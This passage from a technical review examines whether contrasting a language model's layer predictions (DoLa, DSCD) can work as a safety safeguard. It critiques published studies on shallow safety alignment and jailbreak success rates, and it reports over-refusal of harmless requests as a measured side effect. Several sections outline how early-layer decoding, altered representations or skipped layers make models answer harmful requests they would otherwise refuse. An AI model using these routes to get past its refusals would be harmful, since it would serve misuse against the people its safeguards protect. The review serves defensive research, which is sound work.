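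O'Brien and Lewis found that too much contrast can reduce accuracy. They tested four sizes of LLaMA on the maths problems in GSM8K, each with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. The 65B model's accuracy rose from 51.0 per cent without contrast to 57.7 per cent at β = 0.25, then fell to 44.6 per cent at β = 1. The 7B model did best at β = 0.5. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that no fixed strength worked consistently. With a Llama model, 0.25 suited one question-answering dataset and 0.75 suited another, so the paper's method adjusts the strength automatically. Neither test contrasted layers or measured safety, but both suggest that developers would have to tune β for each use.

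Chang and colleagues offer an explanation for this sensitivity. The score above equals log q_N + β(log q_N − log q_M), so it starts at the final prediction and continues in the direction of the change. They proved that if logits change linearly with the logarithm of model size, two-model contrast recovers the logits of a much larger hypothetical model, up to a scaling factor. For models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and β = 1, the hypothetical model would have about 680 billion parameters. They suspect that the best strength varies between tasks because logits often don't follow this linear relationship.

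Contrasting layer 32 with layer 16 at β = 1 is analogous to extrapolating to a hypothetical layer 48. It lowers the odds of a harmful token further if they fell between layers 16 and 32, and raises them further if they rose.

### From one token to a whole answer

The calculations so far assume that a harmful token and a safe one compete for the same position, which isn't the case in much harmful text. The message "We know which bus you take home" can be a threat even though every word in it is ordinary. When the model generates "bus", the main alternatives may be "train" and "road", which are no safer, so suppressing "bus" would change the wording without removing the threat.

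Developers of language model monitors have run into this problem when labelling data. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, a single token may have no stable safety label because harm often comes from how words combine and depends on context. For their benchmark, the developers therefore labelled the first sentence of each reply, then the first two sentences together, and so on. The harmful part begins with the sentence that first makes the accumulated text unsafe.

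*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) tested a labelling method that closely resembles contrastive decoding. The method compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored counterpart gave to each token of a harmful reply, and marked the token as harmful if they differed by at least 0.5. A cruder rule, which marked the content words in harmful sentences and skipped function words such as "the", gave better labels. The SingProbe developers still found substantial noise in those labels when they inspected them by hand. A large gap between two predictions of a token's probability is therefore weak evidence that the token itself is harmful.

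The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method for locating the start of unsafe content that takes more computation. For each token in a reply, the developers took the text up to that point, generated several continuations and had a safety model judge the complete replies. A second judge then assessed the partial text without guessing what would follow. The second check was needed because a harmless token can have many unsafe continuations. Layer contrast includes neither check, since it compares layers at one position and doesn't evaluate how the text might continue.

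In principle, the contrast could score whole replies, because the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the complete text. Li and colleagues defined their original objective this way, but split it into scores for single tokens because searching over all possible texts is intractable. Even a perfect search would only find the reply whose probability grew by the largest factor between the two predictions, and that reply could be harmful.

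### Why the first few tokens matter so much

A token-level rule still has an important advantage because refusals depend heavily on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The safety-trained Llama 2 7B model began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. That share fell to 16.4 per cent when the researchers made the base model begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1 per cent with "I apologize, but I cannot".

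These results suggest that a safeguard may need to change only a few token choices. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls the opening tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens" because they steer what follows. But the choice between refusing and complying may come slightly after the first token. Both "I cannot help with that" and "I can help with that" begin with "I", so promoting "I" does not determine which one the model writes.

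Qi and colleagues also compared the safety-trained models' predictions with those of their base models, token by token, on harmful replies. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it partly to the training data, since people rarely write examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses.

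Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training changes a model's weights. Once a reply has started as a refusal, even a base model predicts that it will continue as one. Training changes the weights little when the model already predicts the right token with confidence, so most of the change comes from the opening tokens. They tested this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's average probability for the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for both kinds of reply. They acknowledge that these probabilities fell short of the near-certainty their proof assumes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive more of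 the training signal because they influence every later prediction.

This implies that the best time for layer contrast to stop a harmful reply is usually early in the reply. If safety training barely changed the model's predictions at the hundredth token, the final layer has little shift towards refusal for the contrast to amplify. Any difference between the layers at that point probably comes from ordinary language learning.

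In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that models which refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests at the outset rarely stop once a harmful reply is under way. They then trained simple classifiers to tell harmful replies from benign ones using hidden states from partway through the text. Classifiers that used the hidden states at an inserted marker, of the kind that opens the model's turn, were more than 99.5 per cent accurate. Those that used the last generated token did much worse. Layer contrast computes both of its predictions from the last token's hidden states, where harmful replies are harder to detect.

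But the hidden states of ordinary tokens do contain the warning. SingProbe reads these states with a trained network, and in about 95 per cent of comparisons it scored a token in the unsafe part of a reply above one in the safe part. Applying the output head to a layer gives predictions about the next word, and the head has not been trained to judge safety.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined such models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On harmful requests, an internal signal associated with refusal dropped sharply at the first generated token. Most replies from the two smaller models began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. Contrasting layers at the first token would then mostly affect the choice between words that can lead to either refusal or compliance.

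The opening still strongly affected these two models. Forcing a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", at the start cut harmful replies from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the 7B model and from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the 8B model. Longer openings were not consistently better. A safety prefix also raised the 8B model's error rate from 5.2 to 22.4 per cent on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look harmful.

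Different training can make a model's safety less dependent on its first few words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly models suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Across positions 20 to 100, the average was 9.0 with its training method and 3.3 with a standard one. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the user's intent before producing a token that commits it to refusing or complying. The effect of the safety training extends across that assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. In such a model, a contrast applied only to the opening words would miss the decision token.

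## Where in the network does harmful content appear?

Layer contrast can make a model safer only if the contrast layer assigns a higher probability to a harmful reply than the final layer does. Researchers have placed harmful content at depths ranging from the first five layers of a model to the last few. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured. Some had people judge text produced with the help of early layers. Others measured the distance between hidden states, the probability of words such as "sure", or how accurately a classifier could detect a harmful request.

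### Harmful text from early layers

*Who's asking?* provides the most direct evidence that early layers are less safe. The researchers used two models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset. They told each model to be helpful and harmless, and kept only the instructions that it declined with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This left 169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna.

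They then took the hidden state from one of layers 1 to 5 and passed it straight to the end of the network, so that that early layer determined the first token of the reply. Three people rated each reply as safe, harmful or non-informative. In all, 1,933 people gave 3,922 ratings. Harmful replies became more common in both models, especially in Vicuna, and so did non-informative ones.

The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.324 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.415 when the researchers excluded the non-informative labels.

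The increase in harmful replies shows that refusals depended on computation after the fifth layer, which fits the safety hypothesis. But it doesn't establish that the harmful content was present in layers 1 to 5, because the shortcut applied to the first token. In one example from the raters' instructions, a harmful reply begins with the meaningless fragment "tery." and continues with a fluent numbered plan, which the full network probably generated.

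Refusals depend heavily on their opening words, so almost any first token that didn't begin a refusal might have led the model to answer. Repeating the test with random first tokens would help show how much the early layers contributed.

In a second test, the researchers had another language model rewrite the AdvBench instructions to make them less obvious, and set aside 100 of them. An automatic judge checked whether Llama 2 began to answer or expressed willingness to do so. Llama 2 did one or the other for 39 per cent of the prompts with ordinary decoding, and for 40 per cent when decoding from layer 25 of its 40 layers. When the researchers counted a prompt as answered if any layer after layer 13 produced an answer, the figure was 55 per cent.

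The difference between 39 and 40 per cent is a single prompt. The 55 per cent figure allows many attempts at each prompt, while ordinary decoding makes only one. Two layers that each answered 39 prompts could together answer as many as 78 if they answered different ones. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that any single layer was less safe than the final one. Rewriting had also made about 9 per cent of the prompts harmless, so answering them was the right response.

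If the odds of compliance were the same at layer 25 and the final layer on every prompt, there would be little difference for the contrast to amplify. The odds could also be similar on average but fall between the two layers on some prompts and rise on others, in which case the contrast would make some replies safer and others more harmful.

### Peaks in the later layers

Other measurements place toxicity near the end of the network. Dong and colleagues compared a model's hidden states for a safe reply and an unsafe one. They defined the "toxic layer" as the one where the two states were farthest apart, following an earlier method for editing a model's weights. In *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the layers that gave the highest probability to words of agreement. The table shows the layers identified by each measure.

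| Model | Number of layers | Largest distance between safe and unsafe states | Highest probability of agreeing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 28 | 21 to 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 31 | 28 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 28 | 27 | – |

The two Mistral figures come from different versions of the model. The two Llama 2 figures describe the same chat model but differ by several layers. Ouyang and colleagues count layers from zero, which could explain one layer of that gap at most.

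A large distance between hidden states isn't evidence of harmful content. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so the vectors and the distances between them can grow with depth. Suppose the safe and unsafe states are (10, 0) and (10, 2) at one layer, and (50, 0) and (50, 10) at a later one. The distance has risen from 2 to 10, but the angle between the vectors is the same. The model normalises a state before converting it into logits, which removes the difference in length, so the later pair would give the same predictions as the earlier one.

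The distance also stays the same when the safe and unsafe replies are swapped, so the "toxic" layer could equally be the one where a refusal is most distinct. The two replies may also differ in length, style and subject, which all affect the hidden states.

Dong and colleagues also identified a "safety layer" for each token, the layer whose next-token distribution differs most from the toxic layer's. In Llama 2 and Mistral, this was usually an early layer. Their labels therefore place safety early in the network and toxicity late, the reverse of the safety hypothesis. But a layer can meet this definition without making safe predictions. An early layer with almost meaningless predictions would also qualify, because its predictions differ greatly from any late layer's.

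In Qwen2, the safety layers were deep in the network, which the researchers attributed to the model's gating mechanism. They also found that the layer they associated with false statements could be the same as the toxic layer or the safety layer, so the labels don't mark separate safe and harmful regions of a model.

Subtracting the toxic layer alone raised Llama 2's average safety score by about 4 points, which suggests that the distance measure picks out something useful. If that gain is reliable, then on at least some prompts the odds of a harmful token must have fallen between that layer and the output.

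### Measuring words of agreement

Ouyang and colleagues applied the model's output head to every layer, as in early exit. They used 100 harmful AdvBench instructions and a list of agreeing words such as "sure", "absolutely" and "yes". Their score for layer l is

S(l) = (1/N) Σ Σ q_l(t),

where N is the number of prompts, q_l is the next-token distribution at layer l, and the sums run over the prompts and the words t on the list. If a layer gave the three words above probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.05, its score for that prompt would be 0.16. The average score generally rose with depth, and only layers towards the end had much higher values.

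This score is closer to what layer contrast uses, because both come from next-token distributions. But it covers only one side of the odds condition, which also needs the probability of a safe alternative. A layer that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20 and "Sorry" 0.10 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.20 and 0.70, even though "Sure" is more likely in the first layer and "Sorry" in the second.

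Agreement is also only a rough sign of harm. "Yes" can begin a warning, and a harmful reply can begin with "Here" or "First". The researchers acknowledge that their method depends on a well-chosen word list, because models respond to these words differently.

Editing the models provides a rough test of whether the score tracks harmful behaviour. Each model was trained to unlearn harmful replies, with changes only to layers 29 and 30 in Mistral and layers 30 and 31 in Llama 2. The scores fell sharply around the edited layers and at the final layer.

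Jailbreak success rates fell in some cases and rose in others. In Llama 2, the success rate fell from 14.4 to 13.5 per cent for one type of jailbreak and from 38.6 to 34.1 per cent for another, but rose from 62 to 70 per cent for a third. In Mistral, the success rates for the first two types rose from 41.4 to 58.7 per cent and from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent, but a GPT-based judge rated the model's replies to both as less harmful on average. The probability of agreeing words can therefore fall without a similar fall in successful attacks.

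These results are a weak test of the Llama 2 peak in particular, because the edited layers were well above layers 21 to 24, where the score was highest.

### How a late peak affects the contrast

If the odds of compliance peak partway through the network and then fall, the choice of contrast layer determines whether the method helps. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. In every row, the final layer gives "Sure" a probability of 0.45, "Sorry" 0.35 and a third token 0.20, so greedy decoding without contrast would pick "Sure".

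| Contrast layer | Its probabilities (Sure, Sorry, other) | Divergence from final layer | After the contrast (Sure, Sorry, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02, 0.04, 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.72, 0.28, 0.01 |
| At the peak | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.13, 0.68, 0.19 |
| Just before the final layer | 0.46, 0.34, 0.20 | below 0.001 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 |

At the early layer, neither reply is likely, and the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are only 1 to 2. They rise to about 1.3 to 1 by the final layer, so contrasting the final layer with the early one makes "Sure" more likely. At the peak layer, the odds are 7 to 1. They fall by the final layer, so the contrast makes "Sorry" clearly the most likely token. The layer just before the end makes nearly the same prediction as the final layer, so the contrast leaves the three tokens almost tied.

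DoLa would select the early layer here, which would promote compliance. If the candidates came only from the upper half of the network, it would select the peak layer and promote a refusal. The bucket setting could therefore determine whether the safeguard helps or does harm.

Ouyang and colleagues found spikes in the probability of agreeing words, which are consistent with the peak in this example. But without the corresponding probabilities for refusals, the spikes don't show that the odds of compliance followed the same path. If those odds instead rose all the way to the output, no earlier layer would satisfy the condition, and contrasting with any of them would favour the harmful token.

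Some evidence also suggests that very early layers contain little information about refusal. *Who's asking?* compared the directions of two vectors at each layer of Llama 2 13B, one built from statements about refusing and the other from statements about agreeing to answer. The vectors pointed in very similar directions up to layer 7, then diverged until about layer 15. An early exit before they diverge may therefore reveal little about whether the model will refuse or answer.

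The similarity between the vectors rose again after layer 15 and levelled off around layer 27. The researchers attribute this to how they built the vectors, since both were linked to the answer "Yes" and later layers focus on the next word. So the wording of the test can make a measurement of refusal change with depth.

### Detecting harm and refusing are different steps

A model's hidden states can contain clear signs that a request is harmful even when the model goes on to answer it. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) examined this in models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that can skip any of layers 17 to 32, gave harmful replies 41.7 per cent of the time on a set of harmful prompts, compared with 8.3 per cent for the full model.

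For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a request was harmful from the hidden state of the last prompt token. The layer 16 probe reached an AUROC of 0.946, which means it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95 per cent of the time.

At layer 20, the probe flagged 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully. The count appears to come from FlexiDepth, so the 31 per cent figure may not apply to a model that uses all its layers. The result still shows that information about danger can be present halfway through the network without leading to a refusal.

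Li and Harris then tested whether later layers still affected the outcome after this information was available. They switched a single later layer on or off while the model processed the prompt, and left everything else the same. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In one, restoring a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. They counted a change only if two automatic judges agreed. Another 170 refusals stayed the same, so switching a single later layer could change the outcome but rarely did.

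They also copied the layer-16 hidden state from a request for a tutorial on exploiting login flaws into a matched request for a tutorial on repairing them. The output began with a statement that the model couldn't provide tutorials, but then outlined how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same length did not produce the false refusal. This is only one example, but it suggests that a tendency to refuse can change while the model's representation of the task stays the same.

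The distinction matters because layer contrast uses next-token predictions, not a danger score. A layer can carry strong evidence of danger and still give "Sure" most of the probability.

Such a layer could work well as the contrast layer if later layers turn the evidence of danger into a shift towards refusal. For the 62 prompts that ended in harmful answers, this shift was absent or too small to prevent them. The contrast could still favour refusal on these prompts if the odds of compliance fell somewhat after layer 20, but it would have nothing to amplify if the odds stayed level, however easily a probe detects the danger. Li and Harris measured the danger signal and the final answer, which leaves open how often each case occurs.

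### When and where a refusal forms

Layer contrast acts while the model writes its reply, but much of the computation that leads to a refusal may happen earlier, while the model processes the prompt. Li and Harris made FlexiDepth use all its layers during one of these stages or both. The next table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got harmful replies and the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

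| Where FlexiDepth used every layer | Harmful replies (%) | Refusals of harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 41.7 | 12.0 |
| Processing the prompt | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| Writing the reply | 36.4 | 4.8 |
| Both stages | 7.6 | 7.2 |

Using every layer to process the prompt prevented most harmful replies but also more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. Using every layer to generate the reply had only a small effect on harm. Layer contrast does not restore computation that was missing when the model processed the prompt.

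The contrast can still use this computation at the start of the reply. The model predicts the first reply token from the hidden state at the last prompt token, so any shift towards refusal that formed during prompt processing can already appear in that state. This is another reason to expect the opening tokens to matter most.

Individual layers also had very different effects. On one group of prompts, FlexiDepth gave harmful replies half the time. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during prompt processing cut this to 21.9 per cent. Restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9 per cent, and restoring layer 32, the last one, made no difference. In this model, the layers that mattered most for refusing were a little past the middle of the network.

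That result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that the last few layers add safety. It fits better with *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which found the middle layers important. If most of the shift towards refusal forms by layer 20, using layer 16 as the contrast layer would be more likely to preserve that shift than using layer 28. This prediction comes from a model that skips layers, so it needs to be checked in an ordinary model.

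A model can also give a harmful answer because it interprets the request as innocent. *Who's asking?* changed how the model represented the person asking, and then had it describe that person's motives. Some changes made the descriptions much more charitable and also made refusals less common. In one case, the model explained a request for misinformation as an attempt to create a fictional study that would encourage critical thinking.

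When a model treats a harmful request as harmless, the later layers are unlikely to shift towards refusal. The contrast and final layers would both favour an answer, so the condition for suppressing the harmful token would not be met. The method is better suited to requests for which the model has begun to shift towards refusal, but not far enough.

### Different kinds of harm

The measurements described so far are averages over prompts involving many kinds of harm. A peak at layer 28 could therefore combine fraud requests that peak at layer 24 with harassment requests that peak at layer 30, and a contrast layer chosen from the average might not suit either type of request.

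*Who's asking?* offers a limited comparison by category, using a language model to sort the rewritten prompts. Theft, fraud and requests for personal data made up 28 per cent, discrimination and related abuse 20 per cent, cyberattacks 19 per cent, and conspiracy theories and misinformation 6 per cent. The rest were other harmful requests or prompts that had become harmless when rewritten.

Llama 2 answered theft and fraud requests more often than requests in any other harmful category, whichever method the researchers used. Decoding from earlier layers was about twice as effective as changing the model's hidden states directly at getting it to answer discrimination requests, and it was also more effective for theft and fraud. For the other categories, changing the hidden states with some user descriptions worked at least as well, and sometimes better for conspiracy theories.

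This pattern suggests that the safeguards for different categories may depend on different parts of the computation. The evidence is weak because the test set had only 100 prompts. About six of them would be in the conspiracy category, so one changed answer would move its rate by about 17 percentage points. Early decoding also had the advantage of many attempts at each prompt, since an answer from any of the later layers counted. The researchers concluded that the differences needed more experiments.

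Categories could differ in their representations even if they peak at the same layer. Refusals tend to use the same words whatever the request, but harmful replies vary. An abusive message may begin with an insult, and a fraudulent email with "Dear customer". The odds condition compares the refusal with the harmful opening the model is most likely to produce, so the same boost to "Sorry" may lift it above one opening but not the other.

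For example, suppose that the odds of a harmful opening against "Sorry" fall from 6:1 at layer 20 to 2:1 at the final layer for a harassment request, but rise from 1:1 to 2:1 for a fraud request. Ordinary greedy decoding would choose the harmful opening in both cases. Subtracting layer 20 would change the odds for the harassment request to 1:3, so the model would refuse it. The odds for the fraud request would stay at 2:1, so the model would still choose the harmful opening.

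## What happened when layer contrast was built into a safety method?

At EMNLP in November 2025, Dong and colleagues presented DSCD ("detoxification with self-constrained decoding"), which adapts DoLa to suppress toxic text. DSCD raised average safety scores by about 12 points across four models when a RoBERTa text classifier judged the outputs. When GPT-4o judged them, the gains were only 3 to 5 points on the two models that allow a comparison, and could be due to chance. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

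### How DSCD builds its contrast

DoLa subtracts the prediction of a single earlier layer from that of the final layer. DSCD subtracts a combination of three layers' predictions, which it finds as follows:

- The toxic layer, T, is the one where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe reply to the same question are farthest apart. It stays the same throughout a reply.
- The safety layer, S, is the one whose next-token distribution differs most from T's, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. DSCD picks it again for every token.
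- The hallucination layer, H, is the one whose distribution differs most from that of the output layer, which the method calls E. DSCD picks this layer for every token too, with the same rule that DoLa uses for its contrast layer.

For each token x, DSCD then computes

q_B(x) = q_H(x) − q_S(x) + q_T(x)

and gives the token the score log(q_E(x)/q_B(x)). The plausibility cut-off and the final softmax are the same as in DoLa. Dong and colleagues intend q_B to predict as many toxic tokens as possible, so that dividing by it pushes those tokens down.

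The next table works through one choice with invented probabilities. Greedy decoding from the output layer would pick "Sure".

| Token | H | S | T | q_B | E | q_E/q_B | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 17% |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 2.50 | 61% |
| Third token | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 22% |

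The odds condition from DoLa still applies, with q_B in place of the contrast layer. "Sorry" becomes more likely than "Sure" because the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are only 1.3 to 1 at the output layer, compared with 4.6 to 1 in q_B. Most of this effect comes from T. Subtracting T alone would give "Sorry" a probability of 50 per cent, and including the other two layers raises it to 61 per cent.

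DSCD has two modes. Mode 1 finds T separately for each question by comparing a safe reply with an unsafe one. SafeEdit, the main test dataset, supplies both replies. An operator answering live requests would need to generate both first.

Mode 2 fixes T in advance at the layer that Mode 1 selected most often, which was near the end of each model. It also shortens the list of candidate layers for S and H, to 0, 2, 15, 28, 31 and 32 in the 32-layer models. Mode 2 can run on any prompt without reference replies, so its results are a better guide to how DSCD would perform in practice.

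### Problems in the formula

If H and S are the same layer, they cancel out and q_B equals q_T. DSCD then works like DoLa with a fixed contrast layer near the end of the network. H and S could often be the same layer in Llama 2 and Mistral, where Dong and colleagues found that S was usually an early layer and H was mostly layer 0. Mode 2 leaves only two very early candidates, layers 0 and 2.

The method has a larger problem when T makes nearly the same prediction as E. S is the layer farthest from T, and H is the layer farthest from E, so the two searches will tend to select the same layer. If T and E match exactly and both searches have the same candidate layers, H and S cancel and q_B equals q_E. Every token that passes the cut-off then ties with a score of zero.

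T was close to the output in every model. For Mistral 7B it was layer 31. *The Alignment Paradox* also tested that layer as a contrast layer, using 200 factual questions the model had confidently answered wrong and 200 it had answered correctly. A weak contrast corrected none of the errors and made two correct answers wrong. A stronger one corrected three errors and made six correct answers wrong. The result may not carry over from factual questions to safety, but it suggests that Mistral's last two layers differ in few useful ways.

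A late T may also contain much of the model's tendency to refuse. In one case Li and Harris examined, skipping layer 20 alone turned a refusal into a harmful answer. If Llama 2 also forms part of its refusals around that depth, subtracting its toxic layer, layer 28, would remove some of what the safeguard needs to amplify.

The formula can also be undefined. The values of q_B add up to one, but some can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. In the example above, if the safety layer gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.08, the token's q_B would be 0.02 − 0.30 + 0.20, or −0.08. This happens whenever S gives a token more probability than H and T combined, so it can affect the tokens that the safety layer favours most.

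The paper gives no rule for negative values, and the two obvious fixes have opposite effects. Replacing −0.08 with a tiny positive number would make q_E/q_B enormous, so the model would almost certainly output "Sorry". Excluding any token with a negative value would rule out "Sorry", and the model might comply. Without either fix, the program would typically produce an undefined value that spreads to the other tokens during softmax.

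The researchers must have dealt with this problem in some way, because they also report results for q_H − q_S alone. Both distributions add up to one, so their difference adds up to zero and must contain negative values unless the two are identical. One possibility is that their program subtracted logits, and the paper's discussion of this variant does use that word. The score for a token would then depend on

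(q_E × q_S)/(q_H × q_T),

which is never negative. In the example, this version would give "Sorry" 85 per cent instead of 61 per cent. The two versions can therefore behave quite differently, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiments needs to know which one produced the published scores.

### Overall safety scores

The main experiments used SafeEdit, a set of harmful questions combined with jailbreak prompts. Each score below is the average of five defence success rates, one on the original prompts and four on variations of them.

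| Model | RoBERTa: no defence | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | GPT-4o: no defence | Mode 1 | Mode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 57.52 | 65.93 | 62.12 | 42.86 | 45.72 | 44.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.26 | 51.26 | 48.07 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 42.07 | 57.93 | 56.30 | 36.73 | 41.63 | 42.04 |
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 36.00 | 50.86 | 49.71 | – | 62.40 | 60.00 |

Under RoBERTa, the average gain was 11.8 points with Mode 1 and 9.3 with Mode 2. For Llama 2 Chat, the more practical Mode 2 gained only 4.6 points.

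DSCD's gain on the uncensored model can't be calculated from the published GPT-4o results because they lack a usable baseline. The row labelled as the model's score without a defence has the same figures as the row for Llama 2 Chat, including the fluency score. It was probably copied by mistake, since the uncensored model has a different fluency score in the RoBERTa results.

The gains only partly fit the safety hypothesis. If layer contrast works by amplifying the effects of safety training, a model without that training should benefit least. Yet when scored with RoBERTa, the uncensored Llama 2 gained 14.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the safety-trained version. This may be partly because the uncensored model started from a lower score and had more room to improve. DSCD might also be removing offensive words, which would help both models without requiring a shift towards refusal.

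In another test, Dong and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 2 Chat assigned to existing replies, without having it generate any text. Each of SafeEdit's 1,350 questions comes with one safe and one unsafe reply. The safe reply was more probable for 1,062 questions (78.7 per cent) without DSCD and for 1,077 (79.8 per cent) with it.

Even that small gain is hard to interpret. The cut-off scores every token it excludes as minus infinity, so a single excluded token would make a whole reply's total minus infinity. If the program used a large negative number instead, the comparison would depend mainly on how many tokens in each reply fell below the cut-off.

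DSCD's Mode 2 cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that tailors its jailbreak prompts to the target model, from 0.18 to 0.10 on Llama 2 Chat. SafeDecoding, a safeguard that uses a specially trained second model, cut it to 0.04. If the test used 50 prompts, which would fit these rates, 9 attacks succeeded with no defence, 5 with DSCD and 2 with SafeDecoding.

### Why the judges disagree

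Dong and colleagues distrust RoBERTa's scores, arguing that it can only detect whether certain words from its training data appear in a reply, not what the reply means. They added GPT-4o to check whether DSCD made replies safer or only filtered out toxic words.

This weakness matters a great deal for a method that changes individual words. Suppose a model writes step-by-step instructions for a scam and includes an insult. If DSCD replaces the insult with a neutral word, a judge that looks for offensive vocabulary may mark the reply safe, even though the instructions are unchanged.

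The paper's examples show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of change. One test measured the probability of a swear word after an unfinished sentence that invites it. DSCD lowered the average probability by 48.7 per cent. Qwen2 then continued the sentence without the word, but Mistral's continuation did not change. The example shows some control over vocabulary, but the prompt did not ask for anything dangerous.

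In another example, a jailbreak prompt asks for ways to discredit a politician's position on national security and demands a profane, rule-breaking answer. The model, already edited for safety, refused, added a sentence full of swearing and then refused again. With DSCD, the swearing disappeared and the model repeated much of its earlier refusal almost word for word. A word-based judge could count this as a clear improvement, although neither reply gave any strategies.

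GPT-4o's assessment is more relevant to misuse because it can take the meaning of a reply into account. However, the researchers used GPT-4o to assess fewer models, citing its cost as one reason, and the published percentages suggest that they also used few prompts. For Llama 2 Chat without a defence, the percentages are consistent with 35 prompts in each of the five tests (25.71 per cent, for instance, is 9 out of 35). With DSCD, they are consistent with 49 prompts.

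On those counts, 75 of 175 replies were safe without DSCD and 112 of 245 were safe with Mode 1, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. If each reply is treated as an independent trial, the standard error, which measures how much a difference typically varies by chance, is about 4.9 points. For Qwen2, where both conditions fit 49 prompts, Mode 1 gained 4.9 points with a standard error of about 4.4. The GPT-4o results are therefore compatible with either a modest benefit or none.

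The two sets of prompts for Llama 2 may also have differed in difficulty, which would skew the comparison one way or the other. A fairer test would give both versions of the model the same prompts and count how many replies changed from unsafe to safe and how many changed from safe to unsafe.

In the comparison with SafeDecoding, Dong and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.00 for Llama 2 Chat on SafeEdit without any defence. In the main results, however, RoBERTa judged about 48 per cent of the same model's replies to SafeEdit attacks unsafe, and GPT-4o judged about 74 per cent unsafe. Different rules for counting a successful attack or different samples of prompts could explain the gap. A figure for how much safer DSCD makes Llama 2 therefore means little unless the judge and the prompts are specified.

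### Which layers produced the gain

The researchers also ran DSCD on Llama 2 Chat with parts of the formula removed. The table gives the average safety scores from RoBERTa and the smallest number of prompts per test that could produce the published percentages.

| Quantity used as q_B | Average safety score | Fluency | Prompts per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.52 | 7.33 | 210 |
| H | 60.00 | 6.62 | 98 |
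| T | 61.71 | 6.22 | 70 |
| H + T | 60.82 | 6.33 | 98 |
| H − S | 61.63 | 6.95 | 49 |
| H − S + T, Mode 1 | 65.93 | 6.87 | 135 |
| H − S + T, Mode 2 | 62.12 | 6.71 | 1,350 |
| S − H − T (reversed) | 56.48 | 5.88 | 210 |

The row for H is close to a test of ordinary DoLa as a safeguard, because DSCD uses DoLa's rule to find H. The gain in that row was 2.5 points, about the size of the standard error. Subtracting only T gained 4.2 points.

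Because H − S beat H + T, Dong and colleagues conclude that picking layers for each token works better than using one layer for the whole reply. But the two scores differ by only 0.8 points, with a standard error of nearly 4. The full formula in Mode 1 gained 8.4 points over no defence, which is more than three standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance alone. The ablation can't show how much each layer contributed to that gain, particularly if the versions were tested on different prompts.

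Mode 2 appears to have the largest sample and differs from Mode 1 mainly in its shorter list of layers. Its score is within half a point of those for T alone and H − S. This suggests that an operator using Mode 2 might lose little by subtracting one fixed layer, which would be simpler and would avoid the problem of negative values.

The reversed formula should make the model more harmful, but its average safety score was only one point below that of the unprotected model. On the original attack prompts, it scored 61.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 for no defence and 59.3 for Mode 1. It also had the lowest fluency score, so it may have scored higher there because it disrupted all text, including harmful text. Some of the normal formula's gain might also come from disruption.

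The case for including H is also uncertain. The researchers argue that the safeguard should suppress both false and toxic content because some false content is toxic. However, suppressing false content could also weaken refusals. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) examined attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens, and found that the heads linked to hallucination overlapped with those linked to refusal. Training a model to be more truthful suppressed the refusal heads and made harmful prompts succeed more often.

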